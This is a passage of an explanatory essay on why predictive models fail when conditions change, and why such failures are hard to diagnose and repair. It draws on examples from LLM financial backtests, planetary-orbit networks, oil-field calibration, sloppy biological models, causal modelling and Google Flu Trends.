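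The failure was partly due to how the network received its data. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) point out that the original design divided each axis into 7,000 separate symbols without indicating which were neighbours. They used ordinary coordinates instead and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. They also varied how many past positions the network could use and checked which physical quantities a linear regression could recover from its internal values.

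With two past positions, the regression recovered the force almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.999. With 100 past positions, the R² for the force fell to about 0.9, but the regression recovered the dimensions of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998. The network with the longer history also predicted better, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Someone choosing between the two networks by accuracy would therefore have picked the one that used Kepler's description of the orbit rather than Newton's.

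Liu and colleagues speculate that only a Newtonian network could handle a radically new situation. They did not test this, and whether they are right probably depends on what changes. If a collision knocked a planet off course, gravity would work as before. The Newtonian network should recover once it had two positions from the new path, while an ellipse fitted mostly to the old path would stay wrong for longer. But if the sun lost half its mass, the Newtonian network would fail too, because every sun in its training data had the same mass and two positions are not enough to reveal a change.

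Vafa's two studies show that a network can predict almost perfectly and still have learned a badly wrong structure. Both studies trained specialised networks on one kind of data, so they don't show that a large public model, which has learned from maps, physics textbooks and much else, has the same fault.

The evidence on public models is thin and dated. In the 2024 study, GPT-4 solved every seating puzzle whose clues fixed the answer. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it accepted the same further clues after both only 21% of the time. In the 2025 study, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro received the path of a planet and 10 of 450 force values, and had to supply the rest. Most of their answers were poor. The test used only five solar systems, and stronger models have since replaced all three models. The prompt also did not say that the numbers were forces,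 so the test measured whether a model would apply Newton's law unprompted, not whether it could.

### When a backtest measures memory

Held-out data are a fair test only if they were absent from the model's training data. A language model is trained on text written up to its cutoff date, including reports of how share prices moved. In a backtest on years before the cutoff, the model may therefore score well by recalling price movements instead of predicting them.

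*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2025) gives an extreme example. In July 2020 Kodak announced a large government loan to make drug ingredients, and the next day its share price rose by as much as 318%. Gao, Jiang and Yan gave the language model Llama 3.3 only the company's name, ticker symbol and the date, and asked whether the price had gone up or down. The model assigned "up" a probability of 0.9999. Across many companies and dates, the probability that it would give an answer other than "unknown" fell almost to zero for dates after its training cutoff in December 2023.

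Gao and colleagues then used the model to predict returns from news headlines. Before the cutoff, its predictions worked better for the companies and dates on which it was more likely to give a definite answer without any news. A rise of one standard deviation in that likelihood strengthened the predictions by about a third. The link disappeared in data from 2024, although the test has less power with only one year of data.

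Trading systems built on language models also seem to do worse after the model's training cutoff. *Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested five such systems, all using GPT-4o, in one period before its cutoff and one after. Although the NASDAQ-100 share index rose 13–14% in both periods, the systems' total returns were 50–72% lower in the later one, and their Sharpe ratios were 51–62% lower. When the researchers altered the news, prices or indicators that the systems received for dates before the cutoff, 69–82% of predictions stayed the same. That suggests the systems were relying on memory, though with only three choices (buy, sell or hold), some predictions would stay the same anyway.

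It is hard to keep a model's memory of past outcomes from affecting a test. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) describes a case where GPT-5 denied knowing an outcome but still produced the correct value. *FINCOSMOS* (2026) notes that a model's effective cutoff can be months earlier than the date its developer reports. A comparison based on the reported date may therefore count some unfamiliar months as familiar and understate the effect of memory.

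*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) tested six small and mid-size language models in three periods of the American stock market: the crash and rebound of 2020, the falling market of 2022 and the rising market of 2026. In 91 runs, no model earned a statistically significant return beyond what its exposure to the market and common investment styles explained. The average unexplained return was −2.3% a year.

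The models' memory of past share prices made little difference to these results. When Wang asked one model, without supplying any data, how individual shares had moved in 2022, its answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the true moves. The correlation was 0.25 for dates after the model's training cutoff. Yet its forecasts for individual shares were no better with real names and dates than with disguised ones. Across the models, runs with real names earned 1.3 percentage points more on average, mainly because the agents held more shares.

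Li and colleagues tested different models and more elaborate trading systems, so Wang's findings do not flatly contradict theirs. But they compared only one pair of periods, and choosing individual shares may be harder in one period than in another even if the index rises by a similar amount in both. In Wang's study, two runs that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average.

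Careless timing can also make a model look skilled by letting it use news before publication, even if the model has memorized nothing. Wang tested a simple rule that buys a share after good earnings news and bets against it after bad news. The rule gained 0.32% per trade when Wang matched headlines to prices by calendar date, because some headlines had appeared after that day's closing price. When the rule could use each headline only after publication, it lost 0.07% per trade.

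Tests on later data have mostly been discouraging. *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that on StockBench, which covers March to July 2025, most agents failed to beat an investor who bought shares and held them. This is weak evidence of out-of-distribution failure. Few professional investors beat the market either, since prices already reflect most public news. Wang's agents also showed no clear skill in the years that some of the models had memorised, so their later results can't show a loss of skill.

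### Evidence that models can handle new cases

Questions about future events are a cleaner test because their answers cannot be in the training data, as *Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities* (2023) argued. For the same reason, *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) collects each forecast of an economic statistic before the official release.

AI systems have improved quickly on questions of this kind. In October 2026, AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* that AI systems had taken the top two places in that year's Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines that no AI had won before. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* describes a separate comparison on questions from May to August 2026, in which ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots finished in a statistical tie. In spring 2025 the professionals had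 led by about 20 points per question.

Memorised answers cannot easily explain these results. The results are less informative about regime change, because a new event can still be of a familiar kind. For example, a question about whether a central bank will raise interest rates next month resembles many earlier ones. The contests would test forecasting under a regime change only if one happened while the questions were open.

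Models that are more accurate inside the training distribution are also often more accurate outside it. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new photographs for ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Existing models were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new photographs, but those that had done best on the old photographs generally did best on the new ones. Miller, Taori and colleagues later found a similar correlation across several kinds of image.

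The pattern can reverse when a shortcut is strong. In the X-ray example, the rule that looks for the word scores 5 percentage points higher than the alternative in its own hospital but 40 points lower in the other. The overall average had hidden the reversals that Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues found.

Broad training data can include cases that would be new to a model trained on narrower data. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford et al., 2021) describes a network called CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet. It recognised 76% of ImageNet's photographs, the same as an older network trained on that collection. On sketches of the same kinds of objects, CLIP scored 60% and the older network 25%. Alex Fang and colleagues concluded in 2022 that CLIP's robustness came mainly from the variety of its training images rather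 than its use of captions. The internet contains many drawings, so sketches were probably much less unusual for CLIP than for the older network. Similarly, training the taxi model on random walks exposed it to wrong turns.

### Where finance differs

Raman and colleagues note that financial records may be vast while evidence about important conditions remains sparse, and that privacy and access rules limit how far institutions can pool their data. Vafa and colleagues could generate 91 million random walks because they had the map, but a lender cannot generate more national housing crashes. Rare events also contribute little to average error, so a larger model may improve on ordinary days without improving in a crisis. Simulated data help when the rules are fixed and known, as they were for AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, but a simulated market can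 leave out the reaction that causes the next crisis.

Financial systems, unlike planets, also react to the models people use to predict them. A bank's credit limits affect whether its customers repay, so its records reflect its own past decisions as well as their behaviour. Trading agents can also affect prices. In Wang's replay of 2020, the agents held 69% of their money in shares at the market's peak in February and 14% at its low five weeks later. They traded at recorded prices, with only an allowance for trading costs, so their sales could not move the market. If many large investors had used such agents, their sales could have deepened the fall, as in the example of identical funds with borrowed money.

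Regimes change at very different speeds. Gravity stays the same, and Manhattan's streets change slowly. Lukas suggests measuring the half-life of data, the time a model takes to lose half its initial advantage over a naive rule. Lukas estimates this at roughly three years for deaths in intensive care, one to three years for consumer credit and less than a year for fraud, where criminals adapt to the detector. If a hospital has 7,000 comparable stays a year and its data has a half-life of three years, it would have about 21,000 useful records, however large its archive. These estimates are uncertain, but they help explain why older data may help a lender less than more photographs help an image model.

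Researchers can also intervene more easily outside finance. Vafa and colleagues could force a detour at any step, and a hospital could test its network on images of the same patient from two machines. Lenders can run small experiments too, such as raising the credit limits of randomly chosen customers and seeing who repays, but an experiment run in a calm year only measures how customers respond in calm conditions. Lenders cannot lower national house prices to see who defaults, so they have to rely on places and periods where prices have already fallen, as in the older Massachusetts records.

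## Why the fault is hard to find and repair

A model's owners can notice that it is failing after one day of bad predictions. But a failed prediction gives them little information about the cause. If they don't know the cause, they have to either rebuild the whole model or patch it without knowing whether the patch will work.

### One very bad day

Suppose a fund's model treats daily returns as normally distributed, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1%. One day the fund loses 5%. If the model is right, a loss that large should happen about once in 14,000 years of trading. A loss of exactly this size is far more probable if the standard deviation has tripled to 3%, by a factor of

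(1/3) × exp(5²/2 − 5²/(2 × 3²)) ≈ 22,000

Someone who had given the tripling one chance in 1,000 that morning should now think it about 22 times as likely as bad luck.

The number depends heavily on the normal distribution, and real share returns have more extreme days than that distribution implies. Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom is a common substitute with fatter tails. With the same standard deviation, it implies a loss of at least 5% about once in two and a half years, and a 5% loss then favours the tripling by only 16 to 1.

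The loss also doesn't show what changed. A drop in the average return to −3%, with the same spread, would make the loss 36,000 times as probable as under the old model, so it explains the loss slightly better than a tripling of the spread does. Neither explanation identifies the real-world event behind the change, such as a rival fund selling the same shares.

Some failures go unnoticed because the model's predictions still look accurate. *Model Change and Methodological Virtues in Scientific Inference* (Kummerfeld and Danks, 2013) describes the cod fishery off Newfoundland and Labrador, which collapsed in 1992. Surveys by research trawlers with standard equipment gave fairly dependable evidence about the stock, but they were expensive, so scientists relied largely on how much commercial boats caught for a given effort. They assumed that the relation between catch and stock was fixed. If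 the stock halves while better sonar doubles the share that a boat can catch in a day, the daily catch stays the same, and a model that predicts the catch will look as accurate as before. By 2013 the cod population was less than 1% of its original size, though overfishing had political causes as well as statistical ones.

### Duhem's doctor

In 1906 the French physicist Pierre Duhem argued that an experiment never tests one hypothesis alone. A physicist derives a prediction from a group of assumptions, including some about the instruments. If the prediction fails, at least one assumption in the group is false, but the failure does not show which. With ten assumptions, 1,023 combinations could be at fault.

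Astronomers met this problem twice in the nineteenth century. Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, and in 1846 they found the cause, an unknown planet now called Neptune. Mercury strayed too, and Urbain Le Verrier, who had worked out where Neptune would be, proposed another unknown planet. Nobody found it, and in 1915 Albert Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with a new theory of gravity. The discrepancies had looked much the same, so astronomers could not tell from them alone whether a planet was missing from their calculations or the theory of gravity was wrong.

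A failed prediction can cast more doubt on some assumptions than on others. Suppose a mortgage analyst is 90% sure that defaults still respond to house prices as they used to, and 60% sure of a forecast of house prices. The two assumptions are independent, and an error in either would ruin the prediction of defaults. If that prediction fails, the analyst should still be 78% sure of the first assumption but only 13% sure of the second. The failure counts mainly against the assumption that was less certain to begin with, so the analyst needs other evidence about each one. Here that evidence is easy to get, because house prices can be looked up.

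When a model fails, people rarely consider that the world may have changed. Kummerfeld and Danks note that if one study finds that C causes E and a later one finds that it does not, scientists usually conclude that at least one of the studies was flawed. But each may have been right at the time. For example, penicillin used to reduce staphylococcus infections reliably, but it became less effective as resistant strains spread.

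Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to infer the fault from the behaviour of the whole patient, rather than to a watchmaker, who can take a broken watch apart and examine each piece. Most owners of forecasting models likewise have to diagnose the economy from its overall behaviour, even when they can take the model itself apart.

### An oil field with three unknowns

This difficulty can arise even when a model has few parameters and each has a physical meaning. *Our calibrated model has poor predictive value* (Carter, Ballester and colleagues, 2006) reports a cautionary experiment from the oil industry. Their earlier paper in Hanson and Hemez's *Sensitivity Analysis of Model Output* (2005) describes the experiment in detail.

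The oil field was simulated, with layers of good and poor sand broken by a vertical fault. A well on one side of the fault injected water, which pushed oil towards a producing well on the other. The model had three parameters: how far the layers had slipped at the fault, and how easily fluid flowed through each of the two kinds of sand.

1. The researchers chose true values, including a slip of 10.4, and generated three years of monthly records of oil output, water output and water injection.
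2. They then treated the values as unknown and had a search program try 7,000 settings to find those that reproduced the records.
3. They compared the forecasts from the well-fitting settings with what the true field did in years four to ten.

The true setting fitted best, but the search also found good fits with slips of 0 to 8, 30 to 38, and 40 to 45. The group from 30 to 38 was the easiest to find. The best setting with a slip near 5 missed the records by an average of only about a fifth of the measurement error the researchers had assumed. A company with records of that quality could not have rejected that setting, even though only the true setting gave good forecasts.

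In a second test, the researchers varied the rock properties of the true field by up to 1% from place to place, less than they would expect in real rock that geologists class as uniform. The best fit now had a slip of about 32, and its forecast was useless, as were those of all the other settings that fitted well. The researchers found no way to tell in advance which fits would predict well.

This failure occurred without a regime change or a large number of parameters. In the first test, the model's equations were exactly right. The parameters were identifiable in principle, since the true values fit perfect records best, but realistic measurement error would have hidden the difference in fit. One likely reason is that several different amounts of slip bring similar layers into contact across the fault, so the water behaves much the same for three years.

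Carter told Scientific American that, as far as he could tell, any model that needs calibration would be in the same situation. One imaginary oil field is not enough evidence for so broad a claim. *Forecasting errors from history matched reservoir models*, a later study at Imperial College London, found that forecasts were generally good if the injected water had reached the producing well during the fitted period, in both the true field and the model. A record that includes such an informative event can therefore be more useful than a longer record without it. Even so, a good fit did not always lead to a good forecast. *Construction of the Midge History Match Model* (Wahab, 2010) reports the same problem in a simplified 72-parameter model of a real field, where some settings that fitted equally well gave different predictions.

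A more cautious method is to keep every setting that the records have not ruled out. *History matching with probabilistic emulators and active learning (2020)* describes one version, which discards a setting if its output lies more than about three standard deviations from the observations, after allowing for errors in the measurements and the model. The remaining settings can form several separate groups, as the slips did. If their forecasts agree, the owner can use the model without knowing which setting is right. If not, the owner at least knows that the parameters are still uncertain. The method would have helped in Carter's first test, but not in the second, where none of the remaining settings could forecast the field.

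### Parameters that hardly matter, until they do

Suppose a patient has one unit of a drug in each of two tissues, which clear it at rates a and b per hour. After t hours the amount left is

e^(−a × t) + e^(−b × t)

If both rates are 1, then 0.736 units remain after an hour. If they are 0.8 and 1.2, 0.751 units remain, only 2% more. If both are 1.2, then 0.602 units remain, 18% less than in the first case. A blood test after one hour therefore shows the average of the two rates but almost nothing about their difference.

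Physicists call a model sloppy if its behaviour depends strongly on a few combinations of its parameters and hardly at all on others. In *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models* (2007), Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues examined 17 published models of processes such as cell division and daily rhythms, and found that all of them were sloppy. In all but one, the least important combination could change more than 1,000 times as much as the most important one for the same effect on the model's behaviour. Even with 100 ideal measurements for every parameter, many parameters in most of the models would still have had uncertainties above 100%.

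Sloppiness makes diagnosis much harder but often hinders prediction only slightly. Some of the same researchers had earlier helped fit a model of cell signalling with 48 parameters to 68 data points. After the fit, the plausible range for every parameter still spanned more than a factor of 50. Yet the model made precise predictions about the effects of interventions, and experiments confirmed some of them. These predictions depended on combinations of parameters that the data had determined. *Information geometry of multiparameter models* (Quinn, Abbott and colleagues, 2021) concludes that adding parameters to a sloppy model often does not harm its predictions through overfitting, though a smaller model may be easier to understand.

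This result counts against the idea that more parameters make failure worse, but supports the idea that they make failure hard to diagnose. If a parameter could be 1 or 50 without affecting the fit, we can learn little from its estimated value about the mechanism it represents.

New conditions can also make a sloppy combination of parameters important. After ten hours, clearance rates of 0.8 and 1.2 leave nearly four times as much of the drug as two rates of 1, though both amounts are tiny. Mechanisms that a model leaves out can become important too. *The Limitations of Model-Based Experimental Design and Parameter Estimation in Sloppy Systems* (White, Tolman and colleagues, 2016) argues that different mechanisms matter in different experiments, so an omission that was harmless in the old experiments can cause large errors in a new one.

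Adjustable parameters can also hide faults in a model's structure. *Hydrologists be Gettin' all Epistemological*, a blog post about a 2006 paper by the hydrologist James Kirchner, quotes his argument that tuning makes a model's behaviour depend less on its structure. Tests on new data are then less likely to expose structural faults, because a wrong model can pass them too. Kirchner mentions one type of water-flow data that could determine at most four parameters, while many hydrological models have dozens.

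### One change, three moving numbers

Even parameters that the data settle precisely can mislead, if they do not correspond to separate mechanisms. Let X be rainfall and Y the level of a river, as differences from their averages in suitable units. Rain raises the river, so

Y = X + e

where e is independent noise with a variance of 1. The variance of X is also 1 at first, then rises to 4 as the weather becomes more erratic. Nothing else changes. The table compares a model that predicts the river from the rain with one that infers the rain from the river.

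| Model | Parameter | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| From X to Y | Variance of X | 1 | 4 |
| | Slope | 1 | 1 |
| | Residual variance | 1 | 1 |
| From Y to X | Variance of Y | 2 | 5 |
| | Slope | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| | Residual variance | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Both models describe the data perfectly in each period. In the first, only one number changed, which suggests that the weather changed. In the second, all three changed, and an engineer who had only that model might conclude that the river had changed as well. If the noise in the river's level grows, or each unit of rain raises the river by more, one number again changes in the first model and three in the second.

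In *Toward Causal Representation Learning* (2021), Bernhard Schölkopf and colleagues proposed a general version of this idea, the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a small change in a distribution usually comes from changes in only a few mechanisms, so only a few parts of a causal model should need repair. If that is right, data from two regimes can reveal causal directions that data from one regime cannot, because the true model is likely to be the one in which the fewest mechanisms changed between regimes.

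The hypothesis may be least reliable when people most need it. Around 2007, house prices, lending standards and the supply of credit all changed within a few years. When every mechanism changes, counting the changes no longer distinguishes one model from another. Repairing the causal model is not always quicker, either. Rémi Le Priol and colleagues showed in 2020 that the causal model adapts much faster when the cause changes, as in the rainfall example. But when the change was to the mechanism producing the effect, they found cases where the model fitted in the wrong direction adapted faster.

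A causal model also needs the right equations. *Considering discrepancy when calibrating a mechanistic electrophysiology model (2020)* generated artificial recordings from one model of a heart cell, then fitted a second model with slightly different equations to those recordings by adjusting the strengths of its electrical currents. The fitted model very accurately predicted the response to a new pacing rhythm, so it passed a standard test on data held out from the fitting. When the researchers then simulated a drug that blocks one of the currents, the electrical pulse in the first model became modestly longer, but the fitted model predicted that the cell would never return to its resting state.

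None of the fitted strengths was close to its true value, because the fitting had adjusted them to compensate for the faulty equations. The usual uncertainty calculation also gave high confidence in the disastrous prediction. When the researchers fitted the original model to the same recordings, none of these problems appeared. Every parameter in the second model had a physical meaning, but someone checking them one at a time to trace the failure would have found errors everywhere.

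### Dividing up the blame

Statisticians have methods for dividing a fall in accuracy among its possible causes. Suppose a lender's model misclassifies 5% of salaried borrowers and 10% of self-employed ones. Later, the share of self-employed borrowers rises from 20% to 50%, and the error rate among them rises to 30%. The table shows the overall error rate after each change alone and after both together.

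| | Old error rates | New error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Old mix of borrowers | 6% | 10% |
| New mix of borrowers | 7.5% | 17.5% |

The total increase is 11.5 percentage points. If we change the mix first, it accounts for 1.5 points and the new error rates for the other 10. If we change the error rates first, they account for 4 points and the mix for 7.5. Neither order is more correct. A standard compromise is to average over all possible orders, a method the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a coalition's winnings. It assigns 4.5 points to the mix and 7 to the error rates.

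Haoran Zhang and colleagues applied this idea to causal models in their 2023 paper *"Why did the Model Fail?"*. Their method swaps old mechanisms for new ones in every combination and estimates the model's accuracy each time. They tested it on artificial and partly artificial data, where they knew what had changed, and on real cases. The method needs old and new data that overlap, and a causal graph, which the owner of a failing model may not have. If the lender had no self-employed borrowers before, nobody could calculate what the old relation would have implied for them. The number of combinations doubles with each added mechanism, so ten mechanisms give 1,024.

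*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, the 2023 paper that separates shift from overfitting, divides the loss due to the shift into three parts without using a causal graph. One part comes from familiar but difficult cases becoming more common, one from a change in the relation between inputs and outcome, and one from cases that were rare or absent in the old data. These parts suggest different repairs. A lender with many unfamiliar applicants needs data on people like them, while a lender whose inputs now relate differently to the outcome may need a new input that explains the change. The method cannot identify which mechanism changed the relation.

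Another method divides a model's accuracy among its inputs. Hué, Hurlin and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Driving Forces of Predictive Performance*, use Shapley's averaging to do this for a model of defaults on car loans. They found that a few inputs accounted for a surprisingly large part of the model's accuracy. When they grouped borrowers for whom the inputs worked in similar ways and fitted a separate model to each group, accuracy rose considerably. A lender could repeat the calculation after a crisis to see which input had lost its value. But if credit scores had become less useful, for example, the calculation would not show whether this was because lenders had stopped interviewing applicants or because house prices had fallen.

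All these methods need outcome data from the new regime. Their results also depend on conventions, such as Shapley's average, so careful analysts can reach different figures from the same data.

### Looking inside the model

Another approach is to examine what the model computes. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. One of them produced readable rules, including a rule that asthma lowered the risk. The association was real because hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did well. If a hospital had used the model to decide whom to send home, it would have changed the practice that made the rule true.

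A neural network was the most accurate of these models, but the researchers decided against using it on patients because it might have learned the same pattern, or others that nobody had noticed. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a model that adds a separate curve for each input, plus terms for some pairs of inputs. A doctor could see the curve for asthma and correct it without retraining the rest. This is a good example of using interpretability for debugging, because someone found and repaired the fault before any regime change exposed it.

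It also required a person who knew that asthma is dangerous. Julius Adebayo and colleagues reported in 2022 that several kinds of explanation method were ineffective at revealing an image model's reliance on a misleading feature when the user did not already know which feature to look for. In experiments that Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues published in 2021, people predicted apartment prices with a model's help. Those who could see how a simple model worked were worse at noticing and correcting its serious mistakes, probably because they had too much information to attend to.

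In large neural networks, the fault may have no single location. A network can spread one concept over many neurons and use one neuron for many concepts. Even finding where a network stores something does not necessarily show where to repair it. In 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues found that the layer where one method located a fact in a language model was a poor guide to which layer was best to edit.

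Researchers at the AI company Anthropic have put a lot of effort into this work. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team was moving away from trying to explain networks completely, which had proved difficult, and towards safety work that could be useful within 18 months. The team was having more success with tools that translate a network's internal activity into text. Anthropic already monitors deployed models using systems based on these tools, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

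Even without fully explaining a network, tools of this kind could help its owner notice that it relies on something suspicious. They help less when the change happens outside the model. An analyst in 2006 could read the loan-to-value coefficient in a mortgage model, but reading it would not have revealed that house prices were about to fall.

### Refitting on a short record

An owner who can't locate the fault can refit everything, if there are enough new data. For a linear regression with p coefficients and normally distributed inputs, refitting on n new cases raises the average squared error above its minimum by

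σ² × p / (n − p − 1)

where σ² is the variance of the noise. The table applies this to monthly data.

| Coefficients | Extra error after 24 months | Months until extra error falls to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 23 |
| 10 | 77% | 111 |
| 20 | 667% | 221 |

More parameters make repair harder here. With 20 coefficients, the owner would wait more than 18 years, and the new regime might well end before then.

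Owners can still keep most of the old parameters and refit only a few, which is why the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis matters for repair as well as diagnosis. In the rainfall example, only the variance of X needs a new estimate in the causal model. The same approach can work in neural networks with millions of parameters. Polina Kirichenko and colleagues showed in 2022 that image networks that relied on misleading backgrounds had often learned the right features too. Retraining only the last layer, on images where the background no longer predicted the answer, matched or beat more elaborate methods. This requires knowing what the misleading feature is, or at least having data in which it doesn't predict the answer. Yoonho Lee and colleagues found that the best layers to retrain depended on the change. The first few layers were best for blurred or otherwise corrupted images.

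An owner must also decide how much old data to keep. Suppose the owner wants to estimate the current average of a monthly figure whose noise has a variance of 1, and has 36 months of data from before a break and 4 from after it. Using only the new months gives an expected squared error of 0.25. Using all 40 gives 0.10 if the break moved the average by 0.3, but 7.3 if it moved the average by 3. The better choice therefore depends on the size of the change, and four months may be too few to tell a small change from a moderate one.

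Kummerfeld and Danks prove that no method can be both consistent and diligent. A method is consistent if it converges on the truth when the world stays the same, and diligent if its errors stay within a limit when the world changes. An average of all past months is consistent, but if the true value moves by 3 after 1,000 stable months, the average will still be wrong by 1.5 after another 1,000. An average of the last 12 months recovers within a year, but its expected squared error never falls below 1/12, however long the true value stays the same. A modeller who wants a quick recovery has to accept less accuracy in stable periods.

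### Patches

Owners often adjust a failing model without refitting it. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), D. Sculley and colleagues at Google summed up one difficulty with this as "changing anything changes everything". Suppose two equally accurate gauges measure a river, and a model averages them with weights of 0.5 each. If the first gauge wears out and its error variance rises from 1 to 4, the best weights become 0.2 and 0.8. The second gauge's weight has to change even though that gauge works as before. In a model with hundreds of overlapping inputs, repairing one can mean that the weights on many others need to change.

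Patches can also accumulate around a fault and make it harder to repair. If a bank's model predicts a default rate 4 percentage points too low, the team that sets interest rates may add 4 points to its output. If the modellers later correct the fault while that patch is still in place, the interest rates will be based on a default rate 4 points too high. Sculley and colleagues warn that a chain of such corrections can create a system in which improving any single part makes the whole worse.

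In November 2007, Standard & Poor's applied another patch when it raised its predicted defaults on undocumented loans by 60%. The agency had roughly located the problem, since models did make unusually large errors on these loans. But a single multiplier can't separate the effect of falling house prices from the effect of overstated incomes. The first would fade when prices recovered and the second when lenders went back to checking incomes, so nobody could tell from the multiplier when to remove it.

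Google Flu Trends shows how repeated repairs can miss the cause of a model's failure. The system, which Google's engineers described in 2009, estimated how many Americans were visiting doctors with flu-like illness from Google searches for terms selected from 50 million candidates. Puy (2022), in *How a quest for mathematical truth and complex models can lead to useless scientific predictions*, recounts that it missed the 2009 swine flu outbreak. The engineers made the model more complex, but it then overestimated visits to doctors in 2011–2013, in some cases by more than 50%.

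David Lazer and colleagues offered a diagnosis in 2014. The engineers had matched the 50 million search terms to only 1,152 data points, so some terms were bound to fit by chance, which is overfitting. Other terms, such as those about high-school basketball, followed the winter rather than the flu. Their association with flu was real but broke down when swine flu arrived outside the usual season. Google had also kept changing its search engine, partly by suggesting searches to users, which altered what people typed. Adding terms to the model would not have fixed this last problem.

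A team led by the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer later found that a rule with one input, the last reported flu rate, did better. It predicted that this week's rate would be the same. Like other crude rules, it recovered quickly after a location shift. The searches were still useful. Lazer and colleagues got better results by combining them with recent medical reports and regularly recalibrating the model than from either source alone.

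### When retraining is enough

When a black-box model fails, it is often sensible for its owner to retrain it on the latest data without learning what went wrong. This is reasonable for an email service's spam filter, for example, because users report junk messages within hours and in huge numbers, and a few wrongly sorted messages do little harm in the meantime.

How well retraining works depends mainly on how long outcomes take to arrive compared with how long a regime lasts. If a card company learns about fraud after 30 days and each type of fraud lasts 200 days, its model will be out of date about 15% of the time. If a mortgage lender learns about defaults after two years and a regime lasts three, its model will be out of date two-thirds of the time, even if retraining is instant. Losses while the model is out of date also matter, because a fund with heavy debts may not survive long enough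 to retrain.

Retraining also fails when the model determines which outcomes its owner sees. Suppose a lender's model wrongly classes nurses as bad risks after a crisis. The lender stops lending to them, so it gets no new data on whether they repay, and even monthly retraining leaves the mistake in place. The lender would have to make some loans that the model would reject to discover the error.

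Paul Wilmott, an expert in mathematical finance, told Scientific American that something is wrong with a model that needs constant recalibration, and that nobody would accept a law of gravity whose constant needed adjusting every morning. His objection is stronger when the theory treats the adjusted number as fixed. It is too strict when the number describes something that varies. Weather forecasters, for example, enter new temperatures and pressures every few hours without changing the laws of physics in their models.

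The gearbox's owners could retrain their composite model after someone throws the switch. The model would then correctly predict that the wheel never turns, but it would be wrong again once someone threw the switch back. Wentworth's *Gears-Level Models are Capital Investments* describes an experiment in which people adjusted weights on a wheel to make it roll faster down a ramp. They often found the best setting by trial and error, but their predictions for other settings hardly improved.

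Wentworth treats a causal model as an investment that costs more at first and pays off each time conditions change. A start-up with six months of money left should probably choose the cheaper black box. As an invented example, suppose a causal model costs $1 million, and each change in conditions costs the owner of a black box $250,000 in losses and rebuilding. If the causal model keeps working through every change, it pays for itself after four. If it fails in half of them, and each failure also costs $250,000, it takes eight.

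The second figure may be closer to the truth, because Wentworth is too optimistic about how long causal knowledge lasts. In one of the essay's examples, a company that refinances car loans has to restart its tests of which advertisement works best when it changes where it advertises, but its knowledge about its customers should last. Wentworth suggests the company might discover that borrowers with poor credit usually either go bankrupt or greatly improve their credit scores within two years. But that is an association from one period, and a recession or a change in bankruptcy law could undo it. It would count as causal knowledge only if the company also found out why it held. Kummerfeld and Danks add that every model leaves something out, so a change in what it omits can invalidate even a correct model.

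The failure of a causal model does not always reveal which part is wrong. The oil-field and heart-cell models both consisted of physical mechanisms, but their fitted parameters gave no clue to the fault because the modellers had estimated them all together from the system's overall behaviour. Measuring parameters separately can help, although Gutenkunst and colleagues found that for sloppy models these measurements must be both very precise and complete to give good predictions. Locating a fault may require less. A lender that keeps separate records of house prices, how many applicants its loan officers reject, and borrowers' incomes after borrowing can see which changed first, even if it could never have predicted the total number of defaults from them.
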